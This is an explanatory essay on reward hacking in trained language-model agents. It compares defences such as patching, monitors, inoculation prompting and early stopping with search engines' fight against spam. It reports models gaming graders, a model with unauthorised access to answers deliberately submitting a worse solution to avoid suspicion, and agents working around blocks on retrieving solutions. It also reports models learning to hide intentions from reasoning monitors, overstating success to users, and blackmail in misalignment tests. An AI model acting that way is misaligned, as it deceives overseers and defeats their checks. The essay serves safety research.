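In Thaman's benchmark, 72% of exploit episodes from models that showed their reasoning included an explicit rationale. This is good evidence that the models often connected the exploit with a successful result. It is weaker evidence that they acted for that reason, and it doesn't show that they recognised the exploit as cheating. R1-Zero justified its invented figures as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". Thaman reads such statements as a sign that models treat exploits as ordinary problem-solving.

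Rogero quotes a blunter OpenAI model, which planned during training to skip part of a task and ended with "Let's hack." Its motive is still unclear, because programmers also use "hack" to mean a quick, untidy fix. R1-Zero's politer wording could equally be a sincere description of its situation or an excuse.

A model's sincere reason for a behaviour may also have little to do with why that behaviour survived training. In another of the gridworlds, some of the smaller models walked into water, apparently because they mistook it for the goal. The water ended the attempt, and the models lost points for every step, so they lost fewer by drowning early than by wandering for a long time, and training reinforced the mistake. Someone who read only the models' reasoning would have seen that they were looking for the goal, but could have missed that the reward favoured ending the attempt quickly.

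But reading a model's stated reasoning can also correct a false impression. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent safety score in a gridworld that tests whether agents resist shutdown. Çağatan and Zhao read its reasoning and found that it had mistaken the shutdown tile for an object to collect. After the tile stopped it, the model concluded that the object "must have been picked up". The score alone would not have shown that it came from this misunderstanding.

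The 28% of exploits without a rationale are just as hard to interpret, because they could have come from unstated plans or from habits that needed no plan. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes takes account of a grader without mentioning it. A monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of this in about 5% of sampled training episodes. In tests by Højmark and colleagues, two early versions of OpenAI's o3 wrote about graders in 30–32% of cases but aimed their final actions at the grader in 39–42%. Developers could make models' written reasoning even less informative by penalising its content.

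### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore tried to measure motives without relying on what models write. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that tries to do what users want will act like one that tries to satisfy the grader as long as the grader rewards what users want, so the researchers gave models reasons to believe that the grader rewarded something else.

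The researchers could have stated the grader's and users' preferences in the prompt, but capable models may recognise that as a test. GPT-5.5 did so in one example and followed the users' preference instead of the grader's. The researchers instead trained models on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. For example, one copy of a model might learn that the grader rewards single quotation marks in code while users prefer double ones, and a second copy would learn the reverse. The documents described the preferences but never showed an AI acting on them, so that the model couldn't just imitate an example.

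They included the users' opposite preference because of an earlier failure. When the documents described only one party's wishes, models tended to assume that the others wanted the same. A model might then use single quotation marks to please the grader, or because it thought users liked them too. With two opposed preferences, the measure becomes

gap = rate when the grader wants it − rate when the other party wants it

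If the first copy used single quotation marks in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap would be 30 percentage points towards the grader. A model that followed users would have a negative gap. Højmark and colleagues usually measure the gap between the logarithms of the odds instead, because a rate near 0% or 100% can't move much further.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four coding evaluations. The researchers suspect that this version's training hadn't worked as well. That is plausible, but the method still hasn't passed a full test.

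They then examined four checkpoints of o3, versions saved at different stages of its reinforcement learning. In one evaluation, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it can complete the task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise after learning that the grader and OpenAI's leadership wanted opposite things.

| Checkpoint | Documents describe a grader that rewards completing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty | Gap in percentage points |
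|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise nearly 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded completion made little difference. When it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its word in most cases. Someone who saw only the 9% could easily have concluded that the model was honest. The gap also grew in a second evaluation, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports.

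The results for coding style were similar but less consistent. On average across 14 evaluations, o3 sided with the grader more often as training continued, while its choices between users, leadership and a fictional European law changed much less. But the evidence for an increase was mixed on two of the four main evaluations.

None of this extra training rewarded the model for acting on what it had learned. Yet o3's behaviour changed as soon as its beliefs about the grader did, whereas a habit unconnected to those beliefs would have continued until new rewards changed it. This is fairly good evidence that o3 was planning, at least in the modest sense of choosing actions by what the grader is likely to accept. In one run, the model recalled the leadership's demand for honesty, reasoned that its work would probably be graded on whether the tests passed, and broke its promise.

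The measure by Højmark and colleagues doesn't show that o3 wants reward for its own sake, which Turner doubted ordinary training would produce. The measure would also pick up a model that follows the grader for some other purpose. But the experiment counts against the idea that training produces only narrow habits. Two models from Redwood Research had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. In one, a version of gpt-oss-120b, the average gap on one coding-style choice rose to 86 points, from 33 in the original model. The invented documents never mentioned test files, so learning this exploit seems to have made the model more attentive to graders in general. In the other, a version of Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15.

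The trend during training comes from a single run of o3, an older model by late 2026, and from checkpoints without safety training. The tasks were short. The researchers also had to adjust the documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in another model might only mean that the documents did not change its beliefs. Training on the documents could also have changed more than the intended beliefs, although this would not easily explain why the gap grew from the early checkpoint to the late one.

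### Predicting the next exploit

Current models seem to combine selection and planning. Training selects for behaviour that scores well, and in at least some models that behaviour includes thinking about the grader and acting on the conclusions. Spammers similarly plan while a market selects among them.

The balance between selection and planning affects where a developer should look for the next exploit. A selected exploit has to occur in training before reward can strengthen it. If it occurs by chance in one attempt out of 10,000, a training run with a million attempts will contain about 100 examples that the developer could find. OpenAI traced the goblins in roughly this way. Selected exploits should stay fairly close to what training rewarded, although the goblins also appeared in new situations.

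A planned exploit may leave no such examples. An agent that can read a checking program and predict what it will accept could use an exploit for the first time after the developer has released the agent. Removing every known exploit from the training data would help less against such an agent, because it could work out a new one from the checking program.

Planning also lets an agent guard against detection before anyone has caught it. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Selection can also lead to concealment, because an evaluator that penalises only the exploits it notices leaves the others in place. But this process requires repeated encounters with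 the evaluator, which an agent that plans may not need.

Spammers already want traffic before they try to game a search engine, whereas o3's tendency to follow its grader grew during training. Højmark and colleagues suggest that developers could measure this tendency during training and treat a sudden rise as a warning that the reward favours something they didn't intend. Nobody has yet shown that this would warn them in time.

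## Which defences against outside gamers carry over to a trained agent

AI developers can copy some of the methods that search companies use against spam. They can also limit how hard an agent optimizes and change the agent itself, neither of which search companies can do to spammers.

### How well search engines have held up

Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, tested a common complaint about search by looking at product reviews. Site owners have a strong reason to game the rankings for these, because many review pages contain affiliate links, which earn the owner a commission when a reader follows one and buys something. The researchers wrote 7,392 queries, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils". For about a year, ending in September 2023, they repeatedly saved the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results.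 For comparison, they ran the same queries on ChatNoir, a simple research engine that searches a fixed collection of 200 million popular pages.

| Source | Pages with affiliate links | Pages that looked like reviews | Spam sites among the most frequent sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, through Startpage | 29% | 54% | 9% |
| Bing | 42% | 59% | 23% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 59% | 31% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 39% | 3% |

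The commercial engines returned more affiliate pages than ChatNoir, but they also returned more reviews, which the queries were meant to find. For every 100 review pages, there were about 54 pages with affiliate links on Google, 46 on ChatNoir and 71 on Bing. This rough adjustment removes most of the difference between Google and ChatNoir, but not between Bing and ChatNoir. ChatNoir may also have returned little spam because hardly anyone tries to game it.

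Google made eleven substantial changes to its ranking system during the study. Spam sites often disappeared soon after a change, but affiliate pages gradually regained ground before the next one. Between February and August 2023, the number of affiliate links on Bing's most link-heavy results fell by almost 70%. Meanwhile, the text of the results became more repetitive on all the engines. The most common newcomers among the leading sites seemed to be magazines, some of which had added a low-quality review section to a respectable site. A search engine can't remove such a magazine without losing its better pages.

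Bevendorff and colleagues concluded that the contest was a constant struggle and that Google's changes brought real but mostly short-lived gains. They expected AI-generated text to make it harder, and their data end before most of that text appeared. Search engines therefore succeed by repairing the damage from repeated losses well enough that people keep using them. These losses are tolerable because a bad result usually wastes a few seconds of the user's time or, at worst, leads to a poor purchase.

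### Patching exploits after discovery

When a search company discovers a trick, it can change its ranking formula to stop the trick from working. One change can make thousands of pages unprofitable, and spammers need time and money to find a new trick. The developer pays for an agent's training, however, and the agent may find a new trick during the same run.

Alibaba's Qwen team trained a coding model by reinforcement learning on tasks from public software projects, whose later versions contain the correct repairs. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) says that the team removed the obvious routes to those versions, but that later in training the agents looked for ways around the block, such as reconnecting to the online copy of a project. Agents needed the internet to install software and read documentation, so instead of turning it off, the team blocked commands that seemed to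 combine a project's address with a download tool, and told the agent that the action was forbidden.

The team then inspected records by hand and reported that the new rule had "effectively eliminated" the behaviour. The team did not say how often the behaviour still occurred, and inspectors can count only the exploits they recognise. Still, the result shows that developers can sometimes fix a weakness faster than an agent can find a way around the fix.

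A later study by the same team, *The Verification Horizon*, found that known leaks no longer helped agents in a better-protected environment. Agents searched a project's history in 21% of attempts, but those attempts passed the tests slightly less often than average (57% compared with 60%). They actively looked for a copy of the solution in only 4% of attempts, but 72% of those passed. These are correlations, and agents may have searched the history more often on tasks they found difficult. Even so, the results suggest that patching had worked best against leaks the team already knew about.

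The timing of a patch may matter as much as its quality. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes a coding model whose developers blocked this kind of lookup throughout its training. When they later removed the block, the model did slightly worse. They suggest that the model had never learned to use the exploit well because no attempt had succeeded. A search company can't do this because it doesn't control what spammers learn before they reach its results.

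Developers can also look for weaknesses before training begins. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a programming benchmark, reports attacks on its own checking programs using submissions designed to earn reward without doing the work. A careful search company might run similar tests before changing its formula. Such testing finds only the exploits that the testers can think of, and it doesn't remove an agent's existing habit of looking for exploits, as Gui's experiment showed.

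### Penalties and exclusion

A search company can also lower a spam site's ranking or remove it from the results, which reduces the owner's traffic whatever he thinks of the rules. The threat of this can deter him too, if building a new site would cost more than he expects to earn.

A threat or a rule has a less predictable effect on an agent than on an outside gamer, because the agent has no business to lose. In one experiment, *AuraForge* (2026) told agents not to retrieve the published solutions to programming tasks but left the solutions within reach. The agents retrieved them in 16% of 5,174 runs, and one model did so in 40% of its runs. Rogero reproduces a similar result from METR in 2025. The rate of reward hacking was 80% both with the original instructions and with an added request not to cheat, but 95% when the instructions asked for only the methods that the task's designer probably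 intended. Stricter instructions worked much better for some models in *ImpossibleBench*, so a developer should use them but can't rely on them.

A penalty during training is more powerful because it changes the agent. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team compared a model trained with a monitor to one trained without it. The monitor examined the model's commands, network use and edits, and reduced the reward for suspicious behaviour. The table gives the averages for three benchmarks.

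| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests with no suspicious behaviour | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests with suspicious behaviour | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

Someone who looked only at the total would have chosen the model that cheated more. The improvement in apparently honest work suggests that the penalty did more than remove successes. However, the monitor used in training also flagged the suspicious successes, so any exploit it missed would count as honest work. To reduce this problem, the team regularly had an AI reviewer look for new tricks and added them to the monitor's list.

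Baker and colleagues found in 2025, according to Rogero, that penalising a model for what a monitor detects in its written reasoning can teach the model to hide its intentions while it continues to cheat. Actions are probably harder to disguise than written reasoning, since the agent still has to carry out the exploit. But any monitor that affects the reward becomes part of the proxy, and training will favour behaviour that gets past it. Spammers also learn to evade filters, but the search company doesn't train them, whereas an AI developer can accidentally train an agent to evade a monitor over thousands of attempts in a weekend.

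### Signals that the gamer doesn't control

Search engines can check what a page's owner has done against what its visitors do. The owner writes the text and can buy links, but thousands of visitors separately decide whether to stay. To game the signal from visitors' behaviour, the owner has to imitate them, for example by paying a click farm. That signal can still be misleading, but most of it comes from people who have no interest in helping the owner.

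*The Verification Horizon* reports an attempt to use similar evidence from senior software engineers who used a coding assistant in their daily work. An AI judge labelled 535,737 exchanges according to what each user's reply implied about the previous answer. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Few were positive because satisfied users usually just moved on to their next request. Training on this feedback improved the model's results on five internal benchmarks, by 13.3 percentage points on one of them.

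The team advised against training a reward model on such feedback, because it expected an increasingly capable agent to exploit the model. Learning from users more directly avoids that proxy, but users' approval is still a proxy for good work. Their approval is also less independent of the agent than it looks, because the agent often tells them what it has done. Rogero cites a study by the research organisation Transluce, which found that agents frequently overstated their success in real coding sessions. If a user believes a false report, the judge may record no complaint.

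Evidence about what a program does is harder for an agent to influence. When the Qwen team trained models to build web pages, judges that scored code and screenshots favoured longer code, and the models learned to write increasingly long code. Another judge scored recordings of a program clicking, scrolling and filling in forms on the finished page. Models trained with this judge did better on the test tasks, and their code didn't keep getting longer. Hidden tests provide a similar check, as long as the agent can't reach them and the developer doesn't keep training on the results.

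### Several proxies at once

A search engine is harder to fool when it ranks pages on their text, links and visitors' behaviour than on text alone. Many spammers will give up because each extra signal costs money to fake. A developer can also combine checks on an agent's work, but the protection depends on how many exploits the agent can try and whether the checks make the same mistakes.

Suppose that three checks each miss 10% of exploits. If their mistakes are independent, one exploit in 1,000 will get past all three. A spammer limited to ten attempts has about a 1% chance of finding one. A training run that tries 10,000 different exploits will find about ten that work, and the reward will then make the agent use those more often. If all three checks miss the same exploits, which is more likely if they use the same language model, the run will find about 1,000.

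How the developer combines the checks also matters. One task in *Multi-step SWE* is to work out the layout of a web page. A program that always gives the most common answer for one property would be right about most elements, so it could earn a lot of credit if the checker scored each property separately. The checker therefore gives credit for an element only if all of its layout values are correct, though this means an honest program with one small error in an element also gets no credit for it.

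The Qwen team recommends combining tests, quality checks and monitoring, and argues that no fixed combination will keep working as models improve. Its experiments support the recommendation better than the claim about fixed combinations, since they cover only a few stages in the development of its own models. But that claim is consistent with the history of search engines, which combined many signals and still had to keep changing them.

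### Stopping the search early

A developer can stop training an agent once the results are good enough, but nobody can make every spammer stop. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) worked out when the developer should end training. They represented the true reward and the proxy as directions. If the angle between them is zero, both rewards rank every possible behaviour in the same order. The larger the angle, the more the two rankings can differ.

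Suppose the proxy points due north and the true goal lies within 30 degrees of north. An agent that walks north makes progress towards both. It then meets a wall and has to follow it, 50 degrees east of north. It still gains about 0.64 metres northwards for every metre it walks. In the worst case, the true goal is 30 degrees west of north, which is 80 degrees from the agent's path, so the agent gains only 0.17 metres towards it. The next wall runs 70 degrees east of north. The agent now gains 0.34 metres northwards for every metre it walks, but in the worst case it moves 0.17 metres away from the true goal.

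The rule is to stop when

proxy gain per unit of change < sin θ × size of the proxy reward

where θ is the largest angle that the developer thinks possible, and the change is in how often the agent takes each action in each situation. In the example, sin 30° is 0.5, so the agent should follow the first wall but not the second. This may waste a good opportunity. If the true goal is actually 30 degrees east of north, following the second wall would gain 0.77 metres per metre.

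Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids and branching trees, with randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases without the rule and in none with it, but agents trained under the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The guarantee also holds only if the developer's estimate of the angle θ is large enough, and nobody knows the angle between a reward for passing a given set of tests and a reward for writing good software. The exact calculation is also impractical for large systems.

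Recent coding models show the same improvement followed by decline. In *The Verification Horizon*, the model trained without a monitor kept passing the tests late in training, but it succeeded without suspicious behaviour much less often. The model that Beigi and colleagues trained on flawed tests declined similarly. These results don't test the rule, but they suggest that stopping earlier would have helped. In both cases, the researchers could see the decline only because they had a second measure. For a developer with a good set of hidden tests, stopping when the model's results on them get worse is more practical than estimating an angle.

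### Changing what an agent learns from an exploit

Developers can also try to change what an agent learns when it games its reward. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to exploit coding tests also began to misbehave in other ways. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes the models as sabotaging safety research and reasoning about harmful goals. The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that the exploit is acceptable. According to Rogero, training on human feedback removed the wider misbehaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

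Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, along with hints about how to cheat, and trained it by reinforcement learning until it cheated almost every time. They then measured its behaviour in unrelated situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from introducing a system that would detect misbehaviour. In another, it could increase its influence by falsely accusing a colleague of breaking financial rules.

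Models that had learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined measure of misbehaviour, clearly worse than models that hadn't. In other runs, the instructions included the words "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Those models cheated too, but their scores for other misbehaviour were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. This may be because a model with permission to cheat is still following instructions, so training doesn't reward it for defying the people it works for. Rogero notes that the reasons for the effect are poorly understood. Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit.

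Jose and Stastny next tried to give the model the same permission in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find weaknesses. Afterwards, the model spoke well of reward hacking and defended that view when challenged. A developer relying on these stated opinions would have expected it to score better than the models that had received neither the documents nor the permission. But once it had learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than any of them.

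Inoculation prompting has no real equivalent in web search, because a spam page does the same damage whether or not its owner thinks he is breaking a rule. It also doesn't stop gaming, since the inoculated models kept exploiting the tests. It may keep an undetected exploit from making the agent worse in other ways, which would give the developer more time to find and fix it. Pope and Belrose were right that developers can alter an agent directly, but the results can be hard to predict, as the failed documents show.

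### Whether failures are visible, small and repeatable

Patching works as a defence only when developers can notice, survive and reproduce the failures. Search spam usually meets these conditions because anyone can see the results, one bad page does little harm, and the same trick tends to appear on many sites.

An agent's exploits are often visible too, especially once training has made them common, but they are harder to notice earlier. If an exploit occurs in one attempt out of 1,000, a developer who reads the records of 500 attempts has about a 39% chance of seeing it, while a run with a million attempts would reward it about 1,000 times. More capable agents can also use exploits outside the work that developers are checking. According to Rogero, OpenAI noticed its models' misuse of an internal software system only after it caused a crash.

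Some failures appear only in particular circumstances. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary conversations and programs with undisclosed security flaws. When flawed programs made up 20% of the mixture, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary test questions. When the researchers asked it to format its answers like computer code, the rate rose to 22.3%. In models first trained only on the flawed programs, further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour did not fully remove the problem.

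Dubiński and colleagues found similar gaps after inoculation prompting. Instructions that resembled the inoculation prompt could bring back the misbehaviour, even if they meant the opposite. The effect was weaker when models learned from their own answers, as they usually do in reinforcement learning, but it didn't disappear. The experiments were small and trained models on examples instead of rewards, so the rates may not apply to commercial models. But the experiments still show that a developer can fix the behaviour it tests for and leave the same problem in situations it doesn't test.

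A developer can also be less sure that an agent's failures will be small. A fake result on a benchmark may do almost no harm, but the attack on Hugging Face began with agents trying to pass a test. Cheating can spread to other misbehaviour, so even a harmless exploit can be a bad sign or make the agent worse. The damage depends heavily on what the agent can access, which a developer can limit before knowing which exploits to expect.

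Developers can repeat a failure more easily than people defending against outside gamers can, because they can restore an earlier version of a model and run it again in the same situation. This doesn't help when they can't recreate the situation or can't recover from the first failure. Bevendorff and colleagues noticed that some spam sites had begun as seemingly legitimate review sites and later switched to publishing spam in bulk. A search engine can remove such a site after the switch, but if an agent behaved well until it controlled something important, removing it afterwards might be too late.

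| Defence | Condition it needs | Whether a capable agent meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Patching after discovery | Developers notice exploits early, and replacements are slow to appear | Often for known exploits, but agents have found new routes during training |
| Penalties and exclusion | The penalty reaches most exploits and doesn't mainly reward concealment | Partly. Penalties in training can work well, but the agent may learn what the monitor misses |
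| Independent signals | The agent can't influence the signal | Yes for well-protected hidden tests, less so for users who rely on the agent's own account |
| Several proxies | The checks make different mistakes, and few exploits get past all of them | Only if the checks are truly different and the agent's search is limited |
| Stopping early | The developer knows roughly how wrong the proxy is, or has a second measure | Yes, if the second measure remains reliable |
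| Inoculation prompting | The model treats the exploit as permitted and doesn't learn wider misbehaviour from it | Sometimes, but the exploit remains and particular prompts may still trigger misbehaviour |
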